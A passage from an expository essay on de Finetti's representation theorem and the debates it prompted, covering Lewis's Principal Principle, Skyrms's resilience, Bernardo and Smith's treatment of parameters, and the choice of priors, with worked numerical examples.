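Philosophers were slow to discuss the theorem. In *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, Hintikka (1970) found few satisfactory accounts of its significance and judged the best to be *On Unknown Probabilities* (1957), by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Braithwaite, who was not a subjectivist, had treated the probabilities in a scientific hypothesis as theoretical quantities in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Observed frequencies can lead scientists to reject a value for such a quantity, but never strictly refute it. On that account, an unknown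 probability is no more mysterious than any other theoretical quantity that scientists have yet to estimate. This challenges step 5, because scientists accept many quantities that nobody observes directly.

Hintikka questioned de Finetti's complaint that the usual definition of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability was "nebulous and unsatisfactory". De Finetti had also written that for a subjectivist "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion", and Hintikka asked whether this was not a fairly clear notion. It is clear, but it doesn't justify the textbook description, because earlier tosses of a pin do influence the tosser's opinion about later ones. The textbook description means that earlier tosses would not influence the opinion of someone who knew θ. De Finetti objected to the idea that there is a θ to know, and a clear definition of independence does not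 answer that objection.

Hintikka also used the theorem to defend subjectivism on another point. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking denied that it makes sense to bet on a general law, and cited de Finetti in support. Hintikka replied that de Finetti's results show exactly what such a bet means. Haldane's prior, for instance, gives a probability of one half to the law that an event never fails, and spreads the rest uniformly over θ. The probability of n successes in a row is then

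1/2 + 1/[2(n + 1)],

which is 0.545 for ten trials, 0.505 for a hundred and 0.5005 for a thousand. One failure would settle a bet on the law itself as lost, but no number of successes could ever settle it as won. People can settle a bet on any of these runs either way. Believing the law to degree one half means being willing to pay at least 50 pence for a £1 ticket on an unbroken run, however long the run is.

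Henry Kyburg, who translated de Finetti's 1937 lectures into English, was a more thorough critic. In 1978 he attacked the Dutch book argument, which supports step 1. He pointed out that no sensible person would knowingly accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A person can detect the certain loss by logic alone, so we can't infer anything about their degrees of belief from their refusal to bet. If Kyburg is right, the theorem still describes anyone who happens to have coherent exchangeable beliefs, but the subjectivist needs another reason to say that beliefs should be coherent. Berkovitz replies in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that objections of this kind rest on a misunderstanding of de Finetti's position.

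Kyburg also objected that subjectivism lets people be almost certain about long-run frequencies on hardly any evidence. Suppose that someone who has never seen a certain kind of pin gives it a probability of 0.01 of landing point up on the first toss and, if it does, a probability of 0.02 of doing so on the second. If the tosses are infinitely exchangeable, the long-run frequency θ has a mean of 0.01, and the mean of θ² is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The variance of θ is therefore 0.0002 − 0.01² = 0.0001, and its standard deviation is 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, any quantity has a probability of at least 99% of lying within ten standard deviations of its mean. So before seeing a single toss, this person should bet at odds of 99 to 1 that no more than 11% of the tosses in a very long series will land point up.

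A subjectivist can reply that the 0.02 is a strong opinion, because someone whose probability barely moves after an unexpected success is already confident that successes are rare. A person who would give 0.5 after the first success has a standard deviation of 0.07, and the same inequality then implies only that the proportion is probably below 0.71. Kyburg's objection is still a useful warning. When people judge an endless series exchangeable, their answer to one hypothetical question about a second toss has far-reaching consequences, and they may answer such questions without much thought.

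### Lewis and the Principal Principle

The American philosopher David Lewis accepted degrees of belief, which he called credences, but thought science also needs objective chance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), he gives the example of an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which has a certain chance of decaying within a year whatever anyone believes about it. He begins by asking what people should believe about an outcome if they know its chance, rather than by defining chance.

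Suppose someone is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon. They should then believe to degree 50% that it will land heads. Suppose they also learn that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, yet they remain sure about the chance. Lewis says their degree of belief should still be 50%, because these facts matter only as evidence about the chance, and their opinion of the chance hasn't changed. It may be unreasonable to remain so sure, but that is a separate question. If a reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, the person should then be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance just before noon was 50%, because the report bears directly on the outcome. Lewis calls evidence like the record of past tosses admissible and evidence like the witness's report inadmissible.

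The Principal Principle puts these answers into a formula. Let C be a reasonable set of credences from before any evidence has come in, X the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E any evidence that is admissible at that time and compatible with X. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

The principle also covers people who do not know the chance. In one of Lewis's examples, a person has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, credence 0.22 that it is 0.35, and credence 0.51 that it is 0.8. Their credence in heads should be

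0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

A series of tosses leads to de Finetti's formula. Suppose someone thinks that the pin has the same chance h of landing point up on every toss, whatever happened on earlier tosses, but does not know h. If the chance is h, a particular sequence with k ones in n tosses has chance h^k (1 − h)^(n − k). By the Principal Principle, this is also the person's credence in the sequence given h. If w_h is their credence that the chance is h, their credence in the sequence is

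Σ w_h × h^k (1 − h)^(n − k),

where the sum runs over the values of h that they consider possible. This has the same form as de Finetti's representation, with w_h in place of Q. Conditioning on the results gives Bayes's theorem with the usual likelihood, and Lewis shows that after enough tosses most of the credence goes to chances close to the observed frequency, unless the prior is hopelessly biased. He obtains all of this without mentioning exchangeability, which follows because the formula depends only on k and n.

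| | De Finetti | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Exchangeable beliefs about the results | Belief in an unknown chance, the same for every toss |
| Obtains the likelihood from | The representation theorem | The Principal Principle |
| Takes the prior to be about | The proportion in a long series | The chance |
| Requires of beliefs | Coherence | Coherence and respect for known chances |

Lewis insists that a chance is not a frequency. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads every time, so the frequency can differ from the chance. Imagining that someone tosses the coin forever doesn't help, because countless sequences might result and there is no single one that *would*.

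Single events also have chances, which change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a maze at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. The example is a problem for step 2 of the argument against chance, because the walk need not belong to any series of similar walks. The coin tosses are repeatable, and a subjectivist might calculate the 42% from them. But de Finetti's theorem does not show whether every chance in science reduces to repeatable trials in this way.

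Lewis admits that his account leaves unclear what kind of fact a chance is. He hoped that everything true about the world depends on particular events, such as how each coin lands. This suggests that the whole pattern of events in the world's history fixes the correct theory of chance. But early in that history, a very different pattern has some chance of occurring, and it would make a different theory correct. The Principal Principle implies that the correct theory always has a chance of one, so the proposal leads to a contradiction.

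Lewis considers two ways out and finds both hard to believe. One is that chances might be additional facts that particular events do not settle. The other is that the way chance depends on past events might be the same in every possible world, in which case a perfectly reasonable person who knew the whole past could hold only one set of credences. Lewis leaves the choice open, but does not think the difficulty justifies giving up chance: "If we can't understand it, so much the worse for us." Later realists have also used de Finetti's work. In *Bayesian chance*, Harper, Chow and Murray (2012) propose extending Lewis's account to include de Finetti's results about convergence.

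### Chance as the reason for the symmetry

Lewis's derivation suggests an objection to de Finetti's starting point. If you ask someone why the sequences 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 are equally probable, they will probably say that it is the same pin, tossed the same way each time, and that one toss doesn't affect the next. A realist understands this as a description of a stable chance. Belief in such a chance implies exchangeability, so it seems that people judge the tosses exchangeable because they believe in the chance, and not the other way round, as de Finetti's account has it.

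The realist can argue that people judge tosses of a pin exchangeable because they believe the chance is constant. For ten tosses, exchangeability divides the 1,024 possible sequences into eleven groups, the largest with 252 members, and requires equal probabilities within each group. Nobody considers all these sequences separately, so some simpler belief must lie behind the judgement. People also abandon the judgement if they discover that the pin bent after the fifth toss, as they would if it rested on belief in a constant chance.

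In *On the Reality of Chance*, Vickers (1981) uses a method from Kant to reach a stronger conclusion. Kant argued that people could not experience regular sequences of events unless their judgement presupposed causes, which nobody observes. Vickers applies similar reasoning to an example of Hume's. Someone has often seen twenty ships leave port and nineteen return, and concludes that a particular departing ship has a probability of 19/20 of coming back. This person treats the ships as interchangeable, but they don't observe this symmetry or use "my beliefs are symmetric" as a premise. Vickers holds that a condition that governs judgements without being part of experience cannot be merely subjective, so he counts it as a form of non-subjective chance. This step is hard to accept, because a person's habits can also shape their reasoning without their noticing, and different people have different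 habits.

A subjectivist can agree with the tosser's reasons and still resist the realist's conclusion. The sameness of the pin and the manner of tossing are physical facts, not probabilities, and they can lead someone to judge the tosses exchangeable without first forming a belief about chance. Similarly, discovering that the pin has bent gives the tosser a physical reason to treat early and late tosses differently. The subjectivist can then ask what "the chance is constant" adds to these facts and the judgement they prompt. De Finetti's reversal of the classical view likewise holds that people can base a probability judgement on physical facts, but that the facts don't determine it.

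Past experience also helps to explain why nobody needs to go through all 1,024 sequences. Savage observes that long experiments with gambling equipment have often revealed some dependence between trials, but that skilled makers can reduce this dependence and any bias to very little. People with very different opinions therefore come to agree about well-made equipment. He thinks experience, and perhaps even biological inheritance, can shape a person's opinions without supplying a compelling argument for them. Someone who has learned that the order of results rarely helps to forecast such trials may ignore it when tossing a pin.

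Subjectivists can also let physical facts serve as θ. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, divide the context of a problem into possible "circumstances" and use them to reinterpret formulas that seem to involve unknown probabilities. For the pin, the circumstances might be a heavy head and a light one. The tosser would give a point-up landing a probability of 0.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other, but doesn't know which kind of pin it is. The mixture then expresses ordinary uncertainty about the head's weight, and 0.8 and 0.2 are the tosser's own conditional beliefs.

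The realist has a better case in explaining why the symmetry works so well. When a real pin is tossed repeatedly, the proportion of point-up landings tends to settle down. A subjectivist can say that people with exchangeable beliefs expected this, but their expectation did not cause it. A realist explains it by saying that the pin has a constant chance of landing point-up, so the proportion in a long series of tosses is very likely to be close to that chance.

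Savage thinks that such explanations are circular. Objectivists say that real tosses approximate an ideal sequence of independent events, but they use probability theory to judge how good the approximation is. In their defence, they compare themselves to geometers, who treat a pencil mark as a point and learn from experience when this is safe. Savage replies that geometers may appeal to experience, but a theory of probability is supposed to analyse learning from experience and so cannot assume it. His objection weakens the realist's explanation without supplying another. The order-of-explanation argument therefore shows that coherence and symmetry do not explain why so many things behave as people with exchangeable beliefs expect, but it does not prove that people need to believe in chance to judge tosses exchangeable.

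### Jeffrey, Skyrms and resilience

The American philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms looked for a position between these two. They did not want to add chances to the world, but thought a subjectivist should explain why people talk about chance and why this talk is so useful. Jeffrey provided the main tool in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As Lewis describes it, the construction starts from a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Conditioning a person's beliefs on the true possibility gives the "objectified" version of those beliefs.

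For the pin, the partition could list the possible numbers of ones in the next 1,000 tosses. Suppose the number will be 600. Given that fact, anyone with exchangeable beliefs who did not rule it out in advance must give the first toss a probability of 0.6 of landing point up. This 0.6 has several features that people expect of a chance. It depends on a fact about the world, and people can be ignorant of it or mistaken about it. They can also hold probabilities about it by holding probabilities about the number of ones. Yet it is still a conditional degree of belief, and it involves nothing else except a count of results. Partitions for longer and longer series lead to the θ of de Finetti's theorem.

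Skyrms developed this approach in *Causal Necessity* (1980) and *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). His account, a pragmatic reduction, explains how beliefs about chance guide forecasts and respond to evidence, but it does not define chance. A single definition would be difficult because the appropriate partition depends on the symmetries a person judges to hold. Someone who judges tosses exchangeable needs only the proportion of ones, while someone forecasting rain with a Markov chain needs the proportion of wet days followed by a dry day and the proportion of dry days followed by a wet one.

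Lewis notes that chance in his own theory also fits Jeffrey's construction, but with a different partition. Each possibility in Lewis's partition combines the whole history of the world so far with a complete theory of how chance depends on history. Jeffrey and Skyrms rely on facts that people can describe without mentioning chance, but Lewis's possibilities already include claims about chance, so his version doesn't reduce chance to anything else.

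Skyrms also needed to say what distinguishes a belief about a chance from any other degree of belief. His answer was resilience, the stability of a probability under further evidence. He measured it relative to a chosen list of statements that might become evidence about an event A. Resilience is one minus the largest change in the probability of A that any combination of these statements could produce, excluding combinations that would logically settle whether A happens.

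The next table shows the measure for the eleventh toss of a pin, with the results of the first ten tosses as the possible evidence. All four people start with a probability of 0.5. The largest change comes from ten ones or ten zeros, and its size is the same in both cases.

| How the person forecasts | Probability of a one on toss 11 after ten ones | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
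| (k + 50)/(n + 100) | 0.545 | 0.955 |
| θ is 0.2 or 0.8, equal weights | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| (k + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.917 | 0.583 |

A person's overall probability may have low resilience even though it is an average of probabilities with high resilience. For the tosser with the two-valued pin, the probability of a one starts at 0.5 and could move as far as 0.8. But given that θ is 0.8, it stays at 0.8 whatever the results of the other tosses. Knowing the number of ones in a long finite series makes the probability nearly as resilient. Given that exactly 600 of 1,000 tosses will be ones, the probability that the eleventh is a one is 0.6. It falls only to 590/990, or 0.596, if the first ten are all ones, and rises to 600/990, or 0.606, if they are all zeros, so its resilience is 0.994. On this account, being unsure of the chance means being unsure which of several resilient probabilities to adopt.

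Whether a probability is resilient always depends on which evidence is considered. In another of Lewis's examples, a witness reports after the toss that ten tosses, including the one in question, produced nine heads. The toss could still have landed tails, but the report should greatly change the probability of heads, so such reports have to be excluded. Lewis has no general definition of admissible evidence. The pragmatic account needs a similar restriction, but it cannot describe the permitted evidence as whatever affects belief only through the chance.

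High resilience also does not guarantee a good forecast. The person who always says 1/2 has the most resilient probability in the table, and keeps it however lopsided the results are. If nearly all the tosses land point up, a realist will say that this person was wrong about the chance. Skyrms and Jeffrey can say that the person was wrong about the proportion, having been almost certain that it would be close to one half, and that those who allowed for other proportions have learned from the results. Many people will feel that this answer leaves something out. Schwarz (2025) reports in *De Finetti's Gambit* that de Finetti's approach to chance remains popular in parts of statistics and philosophy but has not won wide acceptance.

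## Bernardo and Smith's account, 1982 to 2000: the parameter as a limit of observables

While philosophers debated what chance is, Bayesian statisticians were using parameters in their daily work and needed to explain what their priors were about. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), the British statistician Philip Dawid recalls that the first Valencia meeting on Bayesian statistics, in 1979, drew basically every Bayesian in the world, no more than fifty people. They had little computing power, so they did simple algebra and a lot of philosophy. Dawid wondered where statistical models come from, and published an answer in 1982. Bernardo and Smith adopted it in chapter 4 of *Bayesian Theory*, which first appeared in 1994 and became a standard textbook.

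### A model before any parameters

For Bernardo and Smith, a model consists only of one person's joint probabilities for every possible combination of observations. For three tosses of a drawing pin, these are eight numbers that add up to one. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, calls this approach "predictivism" and describes it as starting from a single distribution over the observations and rewriting it as a mixture over a parameter only if that is more convenient.

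This is why Bernardo and Smith object to starting from "unknown parameters". At that stage even "random sample" has no meaning, because it refers to observations that are independent given a parameter. They also admit that hardly anyone could write a joint distribution for many observations directly, because it involves too many separate judgements. They therefore look for simple judgements, such as exchangeability, that settle much of the distribution at once.

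De Finetti's theorem then gives the parameter θ a meaning as the limiting frequency of ones. If a person judges an infinite sequence of tosses exchangeable, it is *as if* the tosses were independent given θ and the person had a prior Q over θ.

Other parameters have similar meanings. In a straight-line model of crop yields, the slope is the change in the long-run average yield for each extra unit of fertiliser. Bernardo and Smith warn that priors must respect logical limits on such quantities. A prior for lamp lifetimes, for instance, must not allow the long-run share that last two years to exceed the share that last one year.

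The theorem produces the likelihood and the prior together, and Bernardo and Smith conclude that the two are inseparable. Without a prior, the likelihood gives two point-up landings a probability of θ², which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the likelihood alone does not express a belief about the tosses. Bernardo and Smith say they are in "fundamental disagreement" with statisticians who treat the prior as optional. Lindley also counts the prior as part of the model.

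The boundary between likelihood and prior can also move. A statistician with a single pin might use a prior for θ that peaks at 0.6. A manufacturer with records of a thousand pins could use the same curve to describe how θ varies from pin to pin, and check it against the records. The curve is a prior in the first case and part of the model in the second, but it contributes to forecasts for a single new pin in the same way.

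### A shared model and personal priors

Bernardo and Smith divide a Bayesian analysis into an intersubjective part, which several people share, and a subjective part, which differs from person to person. The distinction comes from Dawid's work. Dawid explained to Vovk and Shafer that a model might be whatever people with different views have in common, such as a judgement of symmetry or agreement about which summaries of the data matter. Bernardo and Smith use this distinction to replace the common description of a Bayesian analysis as an objective model combined with a subjective prior, in which the model is the mechanism that generates the data and the prior is an optional extra that may contaminate the results.

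Suppose Anna and Ben both judge the tosses of a pin infinitely exchangeable. Anna forecasts as if she were drawing from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black, where red stands for point up. After each draw, she returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. Ben imagines the same procedure but starts with two red balls and eight black, because he thinks pins rarely land point up. If k of the first n tosses land point up, Anna's probability that the next one will too is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and Ben's is (k + 2)/(n + 10).

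This scheme is a Pólya urn. Poirier points out that it always corresponds to a prior from the beta family, with density proportional to

θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1),

where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Anna's prior is flat and Ben's peaks at 0.125.

Given θ = 0.6, Anna and Ben both give the sequence 1, 1, 0 a probability of 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144. Their agreement can also be stated without θ. If they learn only that three tosses produced two ones, both give each of the three possible orders a probability of 1/3. They disagree about how many ones to expect, so before any tosses Anna gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 0.083 and Ben 0.036. The next table shows their forecasts if 60% of the tosses land point up.

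| Tosses so far | Ones so far | Anna's probability of another one | Ben's probability of another one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.564 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.596 |

Bernardo and Smith expect this kind of convergence, and Lindley thinks the apparent objectivity of science is really such a consensus. But convergence is not guaranteed. A third person who shares Anna and Ben's model but always forecasts one half will never come to agree with them.

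Consensus also doesn't show that the shared model is a good one. If the pin had bent halfway through the thousand tosses, giving 400 ones in the first 500 and 200 in the next 500, the last row of the table would be the same. Anna and Ben would agree on 0.60 when the recent record is 0.40, because they agreed at the start to ignore the order. Bernardo and Smith seem alert to this danger. They see no real role for objectivity except as a shorthand for shared beliefs, and they call the shorthand potentially misleading.

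Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that nobody had followed up the idea in a big way, and that perhaps nobody needed to, since it is "just a way of thinking about things". Poirier did take it up in economics. He recommends that researchers look for assumptions others are willing to entertain and then "agree to disagree" about priors.

### Truth and predictive success

If a model is a set of beliefs, it is unclear what could make it true. Bernardo and Smith question how deep the common distinction is between scientists, who want to understand the true mechanism behind a phenomenon, and technologists, who only want reliable predictions. They think people ultimately judge theories by their predictive power. Of two sets of beliefs, they are more impressed by the one that consistently gave higher probabilities to what happened.

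Before the tossing starts, Anna gives any particular sequence of ten tosses with six ones a probability of 0.00043, and Ben gives it 0.00012. If such a sequence occurs, Anna has predicted it better, with a probability 3.6 times as high as Ben's. Someone who had discovered a mechanism that makes θ equal to 0.6 would have given it 0.00119. Bernardo and Smith accept that if a specific mechanism governs the phenomenon, a scientist who finds it will have a model that works. They therefore do not deny mechanisms in the way de Finetti denied objective chance, but they doubt that "truth" means anything here beyond predictive success.

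A realist will object that predictive success is evidence for a true mechanism but is not the same thing as truth. In a short series a poor model can beat a good one by luck, which suggests that people mean something more than predictive success when they call a model true. A pragmatist can reply that a model that won by luck will fail in later predictions. This reply, like the definition of θ, appeals to observations not yet made.

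Chapter 6 of the book returns to truth when it considers how to choose from a list of models, which Bernardo and Smith label M. They distinguish three situations:

- In the M-closed view, the person believes that one of the listed models is true but doesn't know which.
- In the M-completed view, the person has an actual belief model that is not on the list, and uses it to evaluate simpler models that are easier to compute or explain.
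- In the M-open view, the person has no such belief model and can only compare the listed models with one another, for instance by how well they predict data.

The M-closed view can also be read in terms of observables, even though it sounds like a return to the true model. For example, a person might give half the prior weight to the hypothesis that an event never fails and spread the rest over other frequencies. The weight on the first model is the person's degree of belief that the run of successes will be unbroken, and the two models together make up a single Q.

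If the list is incomplete, a person can become almost certain of a value that the record contradicts. Suppose a person is sure that a pin's θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and sees 60 ones in 100 tosses. The odds in favour of 0.8 are then 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, and the forecast for the next toss is 0.8, although only 60% of the tosses were ones. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes the general result that, if the true model is not on the list, averaging the models by their posterior probabilities ends up selecting the single listed model closest to the true one.

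Later writers disagree about whether the second view assumes a true model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* defines it as the case where a true model exists outside the list, while *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes it as giving up the idea of a true model and keeping only a reference model. The 2015 description is closer to the account in chapter 4. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) goes further and defines the "data generating process" as what a person would believe after unlimited reflection. Any model the person actually uses then only approximates those beliefs.

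*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes both the first and second views as simplifications, because there is rarely reason to think that any belief model reflects the truth, except in cases such as computer simulations. According to *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025), two people may reasonably disagree about whether a set of data is complex enough to fall under the third view.

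### From "as if" to "must"

José Bernardo made a stronger claim on his own two years after the book. In *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, Bernardo (1996) drops the cautious "as if" and writes that observations judged exchangeable "must indeed be a random sample from some model". He adds that a prior over the model's parameter must also exist, "hence requiring a Bayesian approach". Later in the paper he writes, more mildly, that people must *regard* the observations as a random sample.

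The theorem supports only the milder version. Anna's judgement of symmetry cannot make the pin's results a random sample from anything, since the pin may bend. The theorem also assumes a person who already has a single joint probability distribution over the observations, and who is therefore already a Bayesian about observables. It shows that this person must also be a Bayesian about θ. It gives no reason to have a joint distribution in the first place, so exchangeability alone does not require a Bayesian approach.

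Lindley uses the theorem more to connect Bayesian and frequentist statistics. He writes that a Bayesian who judges observations exchangeable is in effect making the same judgement about the data as a frequentist, and adds a probability distribution for the parameter. But he thinks statisticians pay too much attention to parameters. Vovk repeats his saying that statisticians should concentrate "not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters", meaning the observations x and y rather than θ. One reason is that people can score a forecast once they see the observations, but they usually never see the parameter.

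Lindley still thinks parameters are useful. An apprentice wheelwright learns over many years which wood makes a good wheel, going straight from past experience to expectations about the next wheel. Someone who understands the strength of materials can form those expectations sooner. A parameter expresses that kind of connection between past and future data, and once its value is given, the past data usually add nothing to predictions of future data.

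Dawid drew a different lesson in 2004, in a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem* quotes. A person with exchangeable beliefs is certain that the proportion of ones has a limit, and can define the parameter as that limit. Dawid argues that the theory of personal probability can therefore explain why frequencies matter, whereas frequentists cannot because they have built frequency into their concept of probability. He adds that the explanation applies only in special situations, such as exchangeable series.

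### A limit that nobody can reach

Bernardo and Smith call their interpretation of the prior operational, meaning that it ties the prior to something people could observe. But nobody can observe the limit of an endless series. Changing the first million results would not alter the limit, so no finite record logically rules out any value of θ. De Finetti held that only events someone could verify have probabilities, and by that standard θ seems to have no better claim to a probability than an unknown chance does.

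The best reply is to replace the limit with the proportion in a long but finite series. Anna can bet on the proportion of ones in the next 10,000 tosses, and her probabilities for it are very close to those she gives θ. Bernardo and Smith describe the prior as a belief about what a "very large number" of observations would show. Using a finite series works for most practical questions, because they rarely depend on the exact value of θ, but it works less well for fine distinctions. The pin would wear out long before the roughly hundred million tosses needed to tell a θ of 0.6 from one of 0.6001 with reasonable confidence.

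The reply also depends on the judgement of symmetry. Poirier notes that the theorem commits people to believing that a limit exists in their personal world, but not necessarily in the physical one. If Carla expects the pin to bend, she may not believe that any limit exists, in which case Anna's θ corresponds to nothing in Carla's beliefs.

Some scientific parameters do not fit this interpretation even when the judgment of exchangeability is sound. Lindley discusses measurements of the gravitational constant G. Physicists usually treat the measurements from one place and time as exchangeable and estimate G by their average. Yet later estimates usually lie outside the margins of error of earlier ones, because each set of measurements has its own bias. The long-run average in one laboratory is therefore G plus that laboratory's bias. If physicists think the bias is typically about 0.1 units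 in either direction, repeating the measurement there forever will still leave them unsure of G by about that much.

The limit of observables in this case is the sum, not G. One could define G as the limit of a larger series covering many instruments and methods, but only by assuming that their biases average out. It seems more natural to say that G gets its meaning from the theory of gravity. The account is most convincing for parameters that merely summarise a series, such as a pin's θ or the average lifetime of a type of lamp.

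### A prior exists, but which one?

Bernardo admits that the representation theorem is only an existence theorem. He writes that it generally does not specify the model and *never* specifies the prior. A critic could therefore say that it leaves out the prior, the part of Bayesian statistics that most needs defending.

Bernardo's own solution is the reference prior, a standard choice for people with no relevant initial information. For normal measurements with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its density is proportional to 1/σ. Suppose ten measurements have an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 (dividing by n). His formulas then give a 95% probability that μ lies between 10.5 and 13.5, the same limits as the usual frequentist 95% confidence interval.

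However, this prior is improper, meaning its total weight is infinite instead of one. It gives no probabilities for the first measurement, so it does not come from a joint distribution over the observations. By the definition in *Bayesian Theory*, someone who starts from it does not yet have a model, and the theorem cannot guarantee that such a prior represents anyone's beliefs.

Lindley has another objection to improper priors. Suppose someone regards all positive whole numbers as equally probable. Sorting them into groups of two odd and one even, such as 1, 3, 2 and 5, 7, 4, suggests that the probability of an even number is 1/3. Sorting them into groups of two even and one odd suggests 2/3. He concludes that nobody is truly ignorant about a quantity once they understand what it is.

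Even for a pin, people have proposed more than one prior to express no information. Poirier lists three from the beta family, with a = b = 1 (the uniform prior), a = b = 1/2, and a = b = 0 (an improper limit). After ten ones in ten tosses, the probabilities that the next toss is a one are 0.917, 0.955 and exactly 1 under these priors.

The theorem makes the choice of prior a question about observables, which people can answer from what they know. Lindley calls it stupid to ask for an appropriate prior for the variance of a normal distribution, because σ² is just a Greek letter. A sensible question would be, for example, how much blood pressure varies among healthy middle-aged men in England.

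Poirier describes a method by Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan from 1983 that works this way for tosses. The person names the most probable number of ones in a series, and then judges how much more probable it is than the numbers on either side. Suppose Dora thinks six is the most probable number of ones in ten tosses. She judges it 10/9 times as probable as five and 14/13 times as probable as seven. If her prior belongs to the beta family, these two ratios give the equations

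5(a + 5) / [6(b + 4)] = 10/9 and 4(a + 6) / [7(b + 3)] = 13/14.

The solution is a = 7 and b = 5. Dora has chosen this prior without considering θ, and with it she should forecast (k + 7)/(n + 12).

The method depends on the beta family, which exchangeability does not imply. Dora also has to make fine distinctions between probabilities, and most people would be unsure whether they meant 10/9 or 11/10. The task is much harder with many parameters, and Lindley concedes that the problems are real and largely unexplored. So even if people accept this reply and know what a prior should describe, they may still be unable to produce one.

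### Symmetry without a prior

A frequentist can agree that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, treat them as i.i.d. with an unknown θ, and decline to specify Q. In the terms of *Bayesian Theory*, the frequentist then has a family of distributions, one for each θ, rather than a single distribution. This position does not contradict the theorem, because every distribution in the family is exchangeable.

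The mathematics can even seem to support it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Exchangeable Random Sequences* that he is not a Bayesian and does not find the theorem's Bayesian uses very compelling, but is interested in it as a special case of a more general result. That result splits random processes into simpler ones, provided their probabilities do not change over time. A single series of results comes from just one of these simpler processes, so even an endless series of tosses could reveal only one value of θ, and never the weights in Q. A frequentist may reasonably ask why anyone should specify weights that the data cannot reveal.

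A Bayesian can answer that Q is a belief to revise rather than a quantity to estimate, and that people need it to make forecasts. Without weights, the family allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the next toss will land point up. Using the observed proportion k/n as the forecast does not solve this problem, because after a single point-up landing it gives probability 1 that the next toss will also land point up. Among exchangeable beliefs, only certainty that all the tosses will land the same way would justify this forecast.

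Instead of making that bet, frequentists would report the estimate with a measure of its reliability, such as how often the method gives a correct answer in the long run. Lindley asks which long run they mean. Suppose a pin gives nine ones and three zeros, and someone wants to test whether θ is 0.5. If the plan was to make twelve tosses, the probability of nine or more ones is 0.073. If the plan was to continue until the third zero, the probability of needing twelve or more tosses is 0.033. By the usual standard of 0.05, the same twelve results are significant evidence against 0.5 only under the second plan. Anna's posterior is the same under both plans, because both give a likelihood proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

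A frequentist can accept this and reply that the plan is a real feature of the experiment, while Anna's prior is only her opinion. Poirier suggests that non-Bayesians implicitly have a prior too, with all its weight on the true value of θ. This seems unfair, because they don't know the true value, and a person who really had such a prior would have no reason to collect data. It is fairer to say that frequentists have no single set of beliefs about the observations, so the theorem does not apply to them. The Bayesian argument against them has to rest on the need for coherent forecasts and decisions, not on exchangeability.

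### What a committed Bayesian can learn

In *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes a book by Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms that calls the theorem "a philosophically sensational result" because it frees people from worrying about whether chances exist and where priors come from. He replies that he never had these worries. As a Bayesian, he already sees probability as reasonable belief, and his priors come from his lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data. He adds that he is probably missing something, given how many experts admire the theorem.

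Wagenmakers is right that the theorem does not change his calculations, since the same prior and likelihood give the same posterior with or without it. He follows the British statistician Harold Jeffreys in defining a chance as a degree of reasonable belief unaffected by the outcomes of other trials. A prior over θ is then a distribution over such beliefs, but his explanation of where priors come from leaves open what fact would make one of these beliefs the right one to adopt. The theorem provides a candidate, the long-run proportion of ones.

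It also shows that a prior over θ can capture any exchangeable beliefs about an unending series of zeros and ones. This includes exchangeable beliefs that come from a more complicated model, such as one with hidden causes or with tosses that influence one another.

The Pólya urn shows why this is surprising. Suppose Anna's urn is real, and someone draws from it and adds balls as described. The chance of red is 1/2 at the first draw, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two, so every draw changes the chances for the next one. A second machine picks a number θ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 at the start, and then gives red with that same chance every time. Any given sequence of colours has the same probability under both mechanisms, so no record of the colours could be evidence for one over the other. A Bayesian who models such a series with an unknown constant θ therefore describes what to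 expect from it, but does not learn whether anything in the mechanism is constant.

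## Doubts about the symmetry judgement, 1976 to 2026

Every account of the prior given so far rests on the judgement that the order of the results makes no difference. If the prior gets its meaning from exchangeability, a critic can ask what justifies exchangeability. Since the 1970s, several philosophers and statisticians have argued that the judgement is much stronger than it looks.

### Heads, tails, heads, tails

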